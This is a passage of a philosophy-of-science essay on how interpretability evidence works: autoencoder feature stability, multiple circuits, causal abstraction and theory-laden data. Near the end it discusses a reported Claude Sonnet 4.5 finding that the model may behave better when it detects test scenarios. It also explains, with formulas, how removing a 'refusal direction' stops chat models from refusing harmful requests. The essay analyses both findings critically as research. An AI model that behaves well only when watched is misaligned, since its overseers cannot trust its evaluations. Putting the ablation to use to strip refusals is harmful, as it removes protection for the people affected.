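Some features that did not recur were still meaningful. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary was almost unrelated. Someone who examined only one dictionary would have no reason to suspect that this feature depended on the seed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than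 a list of the features the model truly uses.

Earlier evidence was more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and penalized the sum of the codes. They also found more overlap with that penalty than with TopK.

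In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the others had a match and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. Training on more data reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

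The team removed random groups of stable features, and groups of unstable features four times as large to compensate for unstable features being active less often. Removing the stable features still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. Of the descriptions of unstable features, 38.9% mentioned word fragments, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

Individual unstable features rarely recurred, but together they covered a similar region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders find the same region but divide it up differently, like grids laid over the same field at different angles. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

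The explanation is plausible, but the artificial case is much tidier than GPT-2. In GPT-2, the unstable features still spread over about 60% of the available dimensions by the team's measure, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Agreement about such a large region constrains the features much less than agreement about a plane. The team also concedes that the experiment does not prove every unstable feature arises this way.

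### Different rules and dictionary sizes

Stability also depends on which rule for sparsity the researcher chooses. These are some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for the same layer and dictionary size:

| Rule for sparsity | Average number of active features | Variation reproduced | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the sum of the codes | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
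| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| A learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The penalty gives the most repeatable features but the least accurate reconstruction. Their repeatability does not show that they are the right features, because a method can make the same mistake every time.

Even with the same rule, the results can change with k. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable across seeds with k = 64 and about 56% with k = 128, but almost none with k = 256. It also found that researchers can predict from a single run which features are likely to recur. Given a randomly chosen pair of one stable and one unstable feature, its method ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a prediction based only on how often each feature was active. That could save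 researchers from training many autoencoders, though they would still have to choose k.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They compared the dictionaries by adding features from larger ones to smaller ones. If an added feature improved the reconstruction, it had probably captured something that the smaller dictionary lacked. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", which was among 657 features with no close counterpart in the dictionary with 768.

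Other features in the larger dictionaries seemed to be combinations of simpler ones. To test this, the team trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features, treating each direction as an activation. It broke the feature for Albert Einstein into directions for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. When the team gave a language model descriptions of a feature's parts and asked which of five features they belonged to, it chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

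This is good evidence that many features have meaningful parts, but weaker evidence that those parts are the basic ones, because the second autoencoder is also trained to favor sparse descriptions and a different one could find different parts. It explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size yields a unique and complete list of basic features, and they advise researchers to choose a size that suits their task.

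Researchers are only partly free to choose the dictionary's size, though that advice may sound like McAllister's view that investigators choose their phenomena. When "make sure" appeared in a text, the smaller dictionary's error rose about twice as much as the larger one's. Researchers can decide not to look for a feature for that phrase, but their decision doesn't make the smaller dictionary describe those activations as well as the larger one does.

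Accurate reconstruction is a poor guide to whether features will recur. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders trained on a small fraction of the data often produced reconstructions nearly as good as those of autoencoders trained on 500 million tokens. But in one model, Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features closely matched those of the fully trained autoencoder after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. The team also proved that two runs will eventually produce the same features under certain conditions, one of which is that the training objective has only one best solution, apart from the order of the features. More data cannot satisfy this condition if the objective has several best solutions.

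*PhysSAE* (2026) found a similar contrast in networks trained to solve physical equations. Autoencoders trained with different seeds learned quite different directions, with an average cosine of about 0.35 between matched features. But the study also measured how localised the networks' causal effects were, and this measure was stable across networks trained from different seeds. A broad finding like this may be a better candidate for a phenomenon than any single direction in an autoencoder's dictionary.

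### Structure in the remainder

With the flat pattern, the remainders in the table of lead readings climb steadily from −0.3 to 0.2. If the disturbances were independent, an experimenter would have no reason to expect such a climb, and so might suspect that the sensor was drifting. A remainder with a recognisable structure suggests that the pattern has left something out.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for structure in the error term e. They used about 247,000 activations from each of several language models to test how well a linear formula could predict the error from the activation. Depending on the autoencoder, linear prediction accounted for 15% to 72% of the variation in the error and 70% to 95% of the variation in its size. Larger autoencoders also tended to have trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones.

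In the middle layers studied closely, the part of the error that a linear formula could not predict stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. A better method of computing the codes lowered the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly changed this part. The predictability of the errors would be hard to explain if activations were simply sums of a few directions plus random noise. If dictionaries were merely too small, the remaining error should keep shrinking as they grew.

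Engels and colleagues also replaced activations with their reconstructions, then added back either the predictable or the unpredictable part of the error. Each part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. The error therefore contains information that the network uses, and calling it noise is convenient but inaccurate. This finding also counts against McAllister's claim that all splits have the same standing, because the error shows what this particular split missed.

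### Several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers who search for circuits face the same problem in a different form. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute exclusive or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the team could check every possible circuit.

People can compute exclusive or in several ways. Two of them are:

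(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The team looked for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps of each procedure. To test a proposed match, they changed the neurons that supposedly represented a step and checked whether the output changed as the procedure predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each procedure. On this evidence, the network could be following either one.

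They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with parts of the network and asking what each part computed. Eighty-five circuits gave perfect answers by themselves, and each had 535.8 possible interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total.

The 85 circuits are less troubling than the 159 matches, which passed a stricter test that involved changing the network's internal states. The circuits' test showed only that each circuit could do the task alone, not that the full network relied on it, and some of the circuits may differ only by a connection that contributes nothing. Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying circuits raise a similar question.

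When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of a network's hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one answer, and they doubt that anyone should reject a completely different explanation because it contains one more neuron.

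However, the number of explanations fell as one network had to learn more logical functions at once, at least up to four functions. This suggests that a network with more to do has fewer neurons to spare for alternative circuits. Language models have far more to do, so they may allow fewer explanations for their size. But nobody can check all the possible circuits in a language model. Méloux and colleagues think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

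They suggest that researchers could accept several explanations if all of them are useful for prediction and control. Alternatively, researchers could require more of each explanation, for example that it account for all the network's internal states and justify leaving any component out. A researcher who regards circuits as phenomena in Bogen and Woodward's sense has to take the more demanding option, at least until no further experiment could distinguish between the remaining explanations.

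### Testing whether sparsity is true of the network

The assumption that thermometer errors balance out can be tested because it could be false. Sparsity is a stipulation when researchers assume it only because they prefer short descriptions, but it is an empirical assumption when they claim that the network itself represents each input with a few directions and uses those directions separately.

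One test is whether the activations allow only one sparse description. Suppose a dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can describe the activation (3, 4) with the codes (3, 4, 0) or (0, 0, 5). The codes differ by z = (3, 4, −5), whose squared length is 9 + 16 + 25 = 50. But if D is the operation that turns codes into an activation, Dz = (0, 0), because both descriptions give the same activation.

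Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, use a condition that excludes such cases:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

If δ is small, each code must have nearly the same length as its activation. The dictionary of three directions fails for any δ below 1, since ‖Dz‖² is 0 while ‖z‖² is 50. Checking every combination of directions in a real dictionary would take far too long, so Nelson and colleagues check only the combinations that occur in the data. They show that the codes are nearly unique if the condition holds, the reconstruction is accurate and the data are varied enough.

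The test is useful because researchers can measure the result. They need to compare the codes as well as the dictionaries, because Nelson and colleagues proved that two autoencoders with the same dictionary and equally accurate reconstructions can assign different codes to the same activation. But passing the test shows only that the description is nearly unique among sparse ones, and the network might not use sparse descriptions at all.

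Blank controls give some evidence on this point. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although descriptions could still score well, as in Heap and colleagues' study. Stable features therefore depend on something GPT-2 learned, and the penalty or the TopK rule cannot produce them from just any activations. But the results on the error term suggest that sparse sums leave out part of what the network uses. Sparsity is thus a partly tested assumption, and the evidence supports the stable features better than it supports the claim that a dictionary describes everything.

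Interventions on the original network could test a particular division more directly. Suppose that later layers respond only to the combined direction (0.6, 0.8). Changing the activation from (3, 4) to (7, 1) should then have no effect, because

0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5

which is the same strength as before. If later layers read the two axes separately, the change should matter, since one value rises from 3 to 7 and the other falls from 4 to 1. The original activation could not distinguish these hypotheses, but this experiment could.

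A careful researcher would try many such changes and keep them small, because an unusual activation might have effects through routes the network normally does not use, as in Makelov and colleagues' example. The result might also be mixed, with some later components reading the axes and others reading only the combination. Both divisions would then describe the network correctly, and choosing between them would be like choosing whether to study lead's melting point at one pressure or several.

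## How theory enters the evidence and what survives a change of theory

Experiments can test whether a network uses a particular direction, but the researchers who run them usually already expect features to be directions. Whether this makes their evidence circular depends on how the expectation affects their work. A theory can influence what researchers measure, how they describe the result, which data they keep, or which data they consider reliable. The test is certainly worthless only when the theory leaves the result almost no chance of contradicting it.

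### Motives, words and missing data

In 1919 two British expeditions photographed stars near the eclipsed sun because Einstein's general relativity predicted how far the sun's gravity would bend their light. The theory did not affect where the stars appeared on the photographic plates. Describing data in a theory's vocabulary usually doesn't determine the results either. Woodward's defence of Millikan showed that describing oil drops in terms of whole numbers of electron charges did not guarantee that the measurements would fit that description.

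Selecting data is riskier. In *Evidence Enriched*, Boyd describes an experiment on neutral currents, which most physicists at the time believed did not exist. The physicists first designed it to record an event only if it produced a muon. Neutral currents produce no muon, so the apparatus would have discarded every such event. The team noticed the problem in time and changed the design.

Schindler (2009), in *Bogen and Woodward’s data-phenomena distinction, forms of theory-ladenness*, makes two objections to Bogen and Woodward, the first of which concerns the selection of data. His example is the striped pattern of magnetism in sea-floor rocks, now standard evidence that the sea floor spreads outwards from ocean ridges. He argues that scientists can ignore data like these when their theoretical perspective makes the data seem irrelevant. Scientists can correct that mistake later if someone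 has kept the records, but the muon requirement would have left no records to go back to.

Schindler's second charge is that scientists use the theory under test to judge whether the data are reliable. In *How to Discern a Physical Effect from Background Noise* (2008), he claims that statistics and experimental checks were not enough to separate neutral currents from the background, and that physicists accepted the currents as genuine only because the Weinberg–Salam theory supported them.

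He may be right about why physicists stopped arguing, but the claim is less convincing as an account of the evidence. The Weinberg–Salam theory did not determine how protons would behave in the team's check of Fry and Haidt's neutron simulation, and the check could have failed.

### The eclipse plates of 1919

Schindler's best-known example is the eclipse. One expedition went to Sobral in Brazil with two telescopes, and the other went to the island of Príncipe, off West Africa, with one. Einstein's theory predicted that starlight passing the edge of the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The figure from Newton's theory was 0.87. Schindler, in *Theory-laden experimentation*, gives these results:

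| Telescope | Bending in arcseconds |
|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 1.98 ± 0.12 |
| Príncipe, astrographic | 1.61 ± 0.30 |
| Sobral, astrographic | 0.93 |

The result from the astrographic telescope at Sobral matched Newton's prediction. The telescope's images were blurred, and Frank Dyson, Arthur Eddington and their colleague suspected that the sun's heat had disturbed the instrument. If heat had changed the focus, it would also have changed the scale of the photographs. The team reported the result in its full paper but dismissed it, and Dyson and Eddington left it out when they presented their findings to other scientists.

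The philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour objected in 1980 that the team had kept the images from Príncipe, which were even worse. Daniel Kennefick defends the team by pointing out that Dyson, who probably analysed the Sobral plates, was moderately sceptical of Einstein's theory, and that the rejected plates give about 1.56 arcseconds if one assumes the scale did not change. A new analysis of the plates in 1979 gave 1.55 ± 0.34. Schindler replies that the new analysis seems to have made the same assumption, so it cannot show that the assumption was correct. He concludes that the physicists trusted the plates that agreed with Einstein and distrusted the rest, partly because relativity had already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit.

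Schindler has the stronger argument here, but the result from the 4-inch telescope limits what it shows. That result is above Newton's figure by about nine times the stated error, and above Einstein's by about twice the stated error. Someone who distrusted both astrographic telescopes equally would still have had a reason to prefer Einstein to Newton, unless the 4-inch telescope had a serious fault. The astrographic plates from Sobral also show that the measurement could go against relativity, since on one reading it did. Taking the photographs was therefore not circular by Woodward's standard, but deciding afterwards which of them to believe risked being so.

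### Blaming an error that nobody has found

Schindler thinks scientists can sometimes accept such help from a theory. A well-supported theory gives them a good reason to look harder for mistakes in data that contradict it. In 2011, when physicists reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, most of their colleagues suspected an error because relativity had succeeded so often. The team later found a badly connected optical fibre in its timing system, a fault that existed regardless of what anyone believed.

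The difficult cases are those where the search finds nothing and scientists reject the data anyway. In the 1910s Felix Ehrenhaft ran experiments like Millikan's, with tiny metal particles in place of oil drops, and found charges that were not whole multiples of any single unit. Physicists sided with Millikan. As late as 1940 Einstein wrote that he did not believe Ehrenhaft's numbers but that nobody clearly understood what had caused them.

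Schindler argues that using a theory to decide which data to reject becomes circular when the evidence for and against the theory is about equal. If the only reason to reject the unfavourable half is that the theory is true, the favourable half supports the theory only for people who already accept it. He makes an exception for theories with strong support from elsewhere, which can include facts scientists already knew if the theory explains them in a simple and unified way. J. J. Thomson's work on cathode rays gave such support to the idea that electrons carry a fixed charge.

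This exception is reasonable but hard to apply. Schindler admits that nobody has a precise account of simplicity or coherence, and people on opposite sides of a dispute may each think their own theory is simpler. Finding the fault in the discarded data protects much better against bias. If people leave data out only because the result looks wrong, the record can be biased, and the bias can go unnoticed because the theory is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan wrote "Publish" beside his record of an oil drop from April 1912. He then calculated an unusual charge from it, wrote "Won't work", and never published the result or his reason for omitting it.

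### The assumption that features are directions

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three views of how networks store information: in individual neurons, in directions or flat subspaces that combine many neurons, or in curved regions that no such subspace captures. Most work on features assumes the second view, the linear representation hypothesis.

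This hypothesis motivates the search for directions and supplies the usual meaning of "feature". It can also make researchers miss data. Suppose that a network marks a sentence as a question by making its activation longer, in whatever direction it already points. Four statements have the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and four questions have (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). The average of each group is (0, 0), so a researcher who subtracts one average from the other finds no difference. But the squared length is 1 for every statement and 9 for every question, so length distinguishes the two groups. Sutter and colleagues cite a study in which Csordás and colleagues found that small recurrent networks stored sequences non-linearly.

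Subtracting the average of one set of activations from the average of another almost always gives a direction, because the two are rarely identical, so obtaining a direction is no evidence for the linear hypothesis. Successfully predicting how changing activations along that direction affects new sentences is better evidence, because the prediction can fail. When it does, a researcher who is sure that features are linear can blame the layer, the prompts or the training of the search. Any of these may be at fault, but if nobody finds the fault, the researcher has dismissed a result without knowing what was wrong with it, as physicists did with Ehrenhaft's.

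Astronomers have found ways to reduce this risk. They use general relativity to extract the signals of colliding black holes from gravitational-wave detector data, so they cannot simply cite those signals as proof of relativity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a check in which they subtract the predicted signal from the data and see whether the remainder looks like ordinary noise. It also lists strategies from a 2025 paper by Doboszewski and Elder, such as weakening an assumption to see how much the result changes, and comparing the data with specific rival theories.

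Interpretability researchers can do the same things. Engels and colleagues in effect checked the remainder when they studied the error left by sparse autoencoders, and they found structure in it. Comparing linear with non-linear methods tests a rival theory. Work on causal abstraction has taken that comparison furthest, with an awkward result.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction defines precisely what it means for a network to carry out a simpler algorithm. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) require the network's states to match the algorithm's steps even under interventions, so that changing something in the network has the effect that the corresponding change has in the algorithm. Philosophers have discussed the same question about brains and computers for decades, and an early answer required only that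 a system's states match the steps of the computation. By that standard, a rock would count as performing a calculation if someone labeled its successive states as the steps.

Consider an algorithm that takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 0 or 1:

P = 1 if a = b, otherwise 0

Q = 1 if c = d, otherwise 0

output = 1 if P = Q, otherwise 0

Suppose a network given the same inputs computes the hidden numbers max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a). Both are 0 if a = b, and otherwise exactly one is 1. A researcher might therefore propose that this pair corresponds to P.

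To test the proposal, the researcher runs the input (1, 1, 0, 0), for which P and Q are both 1 and the output is 1. A second input, (1, 0, 0, 0), has P = 0. If P is set to 0 in the algorithm's first run while Q stays at 1, the output becomes 0. The researcher makes the corresponding change in the network by activation patching, replacing the hidden pair (0, 0) from the first input with the pair (1, 0) from the second, and checks whether the network's output also becomes 0. There are 16 possible inputs, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 ways to patch P from one input into another. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these patches for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

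In a real network, P may be spread over many neurons. Researchers then use an alignment map, a reversible function φ that rewrites the activation as a new list of numbers. They replace some entries of the new list and convert it back:

h_patched = φ⁻¹(φ(h_B), with the chosen entries taken from φ(h_A))

If φ is a rotation, replacing one entry of its output is the same as patching along one direction. Distributed alignment search, which Makelov and colleagues used on GPT-2 small, trains φ to make the network's output match the algorithm's as often as possible.

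*Causal Abstraction* (2023) recommends causal abstraction as a common language for the field and warns against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. The framework excludes many such stories, but how many depends on which maps researchers allow. Geiger and colleagues point out that looser limits on the map may admit too many claims about what a system represents.

### When success is almost guaranteed

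Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the map can be any reversible function, any network that performs a task matches any algorithm for that task. The proof's most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every possible output can be produced from some activation in each layer. The network must also have enough parts, in a suitable order, to pair with the steps of the algorithm.

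This result is possible because a sufficiently complex map can keep a complete record of the original input in the entries that the researcher does not replace. After the patch, the list combines the identity of one sentence with the value of P from another, a combination that no ordinary input produces. The network's normal behaviour does not determine which activation should correspond to that combination, so the map can assign one that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. It can do this separately for every pair of inputs, like a lookup table.

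The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so the team also tried to train one. They used two tasks, a comparison task with the same structure as the example above and completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the second task, the algorithm had one hidden variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order "Mary and John … John" or "Mary and John … Mary". The networks were Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and the non-linear maps were small neural networks.

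With non-linear maps, the match was perfect even for untrained models with random weights. The team also found good matches for the trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, neither of which can do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, and even before the first step. On the comparison task, the most complex map scored over 80% on a random network.

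A high score from these maps is therefore hardly evidence about the network, because the map can produce the score by itself. Woodward's test is meant to detect procedures like this, which could scarcely have contradicted the hypothesis. The problem is worse than any in the eclipse case, where measurements from the plates could at least have contradicted the hypothesis.

Linear maps, by contrast, approached a perfect match for the 410-million-parameter model only after full training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability. The team was inclined to count this in favour of linear representation but could not formally justify doing so. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even they can learn part of the task.

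In another important failure, a non-linear map had low accuracy on names that were not in its training data. A map that works like a lookup table has no entry for a new name, whereas a map that captures how the model tracks word order should work whichever names appear. Testing on new material therefore means the hypothesis could fail again. Geiger and colleagues also think that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach the question of which maps to allow.

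Limiting researchers to linear maps does not entirely remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) describes how a linear map can connect two things that the network keeps apart. Its example is a test of whether a noun's gender determines whether the next verb is singular or plural, so that a model would write "the man is" but "the woman are". No competent model does this, but a model may well have one direction that distinguishes men from women and another that controls the verb.

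Suppose that the first entry of an activation is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and that nothing later in the model reads it. The second entry controls the verb, which is "is" when the entry is negative and "are" when it is positive. Both nouns are singular, so their activations are (−3, −1) and (3, −1). A researcher now patches from "woman" into "man" along the direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2):

v · (3, −1) − v · (−3, −1) = 6/√2

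(−3, −1) + (6/√2) v = (−3, −1) + (3, 3) = (0, 2)

The second entry is now positive and the model writes "are". Patching in the other direction gives (0, −4), and the model writes "is". The patch has only used the difference in gender to affect an unrelated part of the model, but the results make it look as though gender controls the verb.

This resembles Makelov and colleagues' example, except that the direction controlling the verb is one the model normally uses rather than a dormant one. The team reports finding parasite features with linear maps in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that agreement under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a network.

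A simple control would expose the false rule in the invented case. If the researcher patches "woman" into "woman", nothing changes and the model still writes "is", which contradicts the rule. Causal abstraction strictly requires agreement for these patches too, so a high score on mixed pairs alone would not be a full match. The control would not help if the false rule correctly predicted the model's ordinary answers.

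### From a recorded number to a motive

These problems matter most when researchers give a feature a psychological name. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model released in September 2025, Anthropic reported on whether the model could tell it was being tested. Researchers looked for features whose activity on test scenarios increased over training. Some of these seemed to represent fake or suspicious content. When the researchers suppressed such features, the model behaved worse in some of the tests.

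It is easy to shorten this to "the model behaves well because it knows it is being watched". That sentence contains several claims, which different findings could overturn:

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The feature had a certain strength on a certain text | A mistake in the text or the code |
| The same direction is active on many staged scenarios and less active on comparable real ones | New scenarios, or a new training run of the dictionary, in which the pattern disappears |
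| The direction represents fake or suspicious content | An equally strong response to something else, such as melodramatic writing |
| The model behaves well because it thinks the scenario is a test | Another explanation of why suppressing the direction changes its behaviour |

In Bogen and Woodward's terms, the strengths on individual texts are data and the recurring direction is a candidate phenomenon. The label adds a claim about what the direction represents. The motive is an explanation, and it needs a theory of how the model's representations lead to its actions.

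The suppression experiment bears on the last claim but does not settle it. A feature for suspicious content could also help the model detect dishonest or dangerous requests. Suppressing it might then make behaviour worse because the model misses those requests, whether or not signs of being observed affect its behaviour. Researchers could separate these explanations by using some scenarios where the request is suspicious but nothing suggests a test, and others where the test is obvious but the request is innocent. If suppression made behaviour worse only where there were signs of a test, the evidence for the claim about motive would be much stronger.

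If researchers later abandoned the idea that language models have motives, they would have to drop the last claim and perhaps rename the feature. This would not affect the strengths recorded on particular texts or the observation that suppressing certain directions changed how often the model misbehaved.

### What happened to the refusal direction

The direction involved in refusals has been through some changes of this kind. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with downloadable weights, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones and subtracted:

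r = average on harmful requests − average on harmless requests

They chose the layer and token position at which the resulting direction worked best. They then removed the direction from the model's activations as it ran. If r̂ is r rescaled to length 1, an activation h becomes

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

For example, if r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0), then r̂ · h is 3, and h′ is (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4). The strength of the direction in h′ is 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0. The models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests when the team removed the direction, and refused harmless ones when the team added it.

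Other researchers have since looked for refusal with different tools. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) found features in a small model, Phi-3 Mini, that increased refusal when strengthened but also hurt the model's general performance. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) trained directions to control refusal instead of subtracting averages. It found several directions that worked independently, as well as multidimensional cones in which every direction affected refusal.

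The interpretation of the direction has changed too. Arditi and colleagues used "refusal direction" to describe what the direction did, and left open whether it represented something else, such as harm or danger. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a distinct direction for harmfulness. Pushing the model along this direction could make it treat a harmless request as harmful, whereas pushing it along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing whether the model treated the request as harmful.

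The effect of the intervention survived. Later teams still accept that removing one direction, calculated from two averages, stops many chat models from refusing. They now describe it as one of several directions that can control refusal, and distinguish it from the model's assessment of harm. The original title's suggestion that refusal depends on a single direction has not survived, at least if it means that there is only one.

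This is a good example of a phenomenon that outlasted its first description, but the change of theory was modest, since all these researchers still think in terms of directions. If the linear hypothesis turned out to be badly wrong, people would need another explanation of why the subtraction works. They could still accept that it works, because the method consists of taking averages and subtracting them, without defining a feature.

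### Keeping the history of the data

A result like this survives a change of theory only if people know exactly how the original team obtained it. Boyd bases a general account of evidence on this point. In her view, evidence includes the original records, every intermediate stage of processing, and information about how people collected and processed them, as well as a final result such as "the effect was 0.70". She calls all of this together an enriched line of evidence.

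One advantage is that seemingly contradictory results may be compatible. Edwin Hubble estimated the rate at which the universe expands at about 500 kilometres per second per megaparsec, whereas a recent estimate from the Planck satellite was 67.8 ± 0.9. They cannot both be the true rate. But "if these assumptions hold, the rate is 500" does not contradict "if those assumptions hold, it is 67.8", and a later astronomer can ask which assumptions were wrong. Similarly, Zhang and Nanda's results with swapped names and with noise conflict only if a report omits how they altered the prompt.

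The history also lets people reuse evidence after a change of theory. Early Chinese astronomers recorded "guest stars", "bushy stars" and "broom stars", categories that do not match modern ones. A broom star had a tail and was almost certainly a comet. A guest star might be a comet or an exploding star, so astronomers check whether it moved and how long it stayed visible. Using the observations recorded under these names, they have worked out that the supernova of July 1054 remained visible until 6 April 1056, a date that helps test modern models of such explosions.

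A result can survive assumptions from outside the theory under test. Boyd requires that such assumptions either fit the theory or make no difference to the test's outcome. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the earth's motion through the ether with an instrument that Michelson had analysed using simplified optics, inconsistent with the theory they were testing. The effect they sought depended on the square of the ratio of the earth's speed to the speed of light, or about (10⁻⁴)² = 10⁻⁸. Correct optics would have changed the answer only in the fourth power of that ratio, about 10⁻¹⁶, far too small for the instrument to register.

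In networks, rounding usually meets this condition because it hardly changes a patching effect. Attribution patching often fails it because its approximation can change which connections seem to matter. If researchers know that a published circuit came from attribution patching, they can repeat the calculation without the approximation, but they cannot tell from the diagram alone that they need to.

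Bogen and Woodward thought that claims about phenomena move between settings, while data stay tied to the experiment that produced them. Sabina Leonelli, a philosopher who studies biological databases, replies that well-packaged data can move too. Someone browsing a database can first judge whether a set of data is relevant without studying its origins, which Leonelli calls freeing the data from their context. They can then consult the details of its origins to decide whether it is reliable.

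Boyd thinks this phrase is misleading, since data that permanently lost their history would be useless as evidence. The disagreement is mostly about emphasis, because Leonelli also expects users to go back to the history before they rely on the data. Some interpretability data already travel in this way. Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on a collection of name sentences that someone else had published in 2022, following Wang and colleagues' study. They used sentences made to find one circuit to question a general method of matching networks to algorithms.

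### What frozen public weights add

Boyd accepts that some evidence is lost for good. If a Chinese astronomer did not write down whether a guest star moved, nobody can go back to 1054 and look. But researchers can rerun a network with frozen public weights on the same text and record something the first team never thought to measure. Someone who doubts the linear hypothesis can run one of the models that Arditi and colleagues studied on the same requests, collect the activations, and look for curved structure that subtracting averages would have missed. In this respect the weights are more useful than any stored set of activations, which would include only what one team chose to save and would not allow new interventions.

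Pythia's public snapshots from different stages of training also let Sutter and colleagues compare linear and non-linear maps before, during and after the period in which a model learned the task. Without the early snapshots, they could not have shown that the most flexible maps succeed even when the model has not yet learned anything for them to find.

The weights do not record the researchers' choices. To reproduce the refusal direction, someone also needs the two sets of requests, the layer and token position, the hidden text that marks the start of the model's reply, and the rule for deciding what counts as a refusal. A different rule could change the measured refusal rate even if the network stayed the same. Anyone with the public weights can recalculate all the activations, but they would need a record like Millikan's notebook to learn which prompts a team tried and left out.

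The feature for suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is harder to re-examine. Anthropic has not published the model's weights, so outside researchers cannot run the model again with the feature suppressed, train another dictionary on its activations, or use new scenarios to separate wariness from awareness of a test. They can reuse only what Anthropic has reported. If the company did not keep the weights and the dictionary, its own researchers would have the same limitation.
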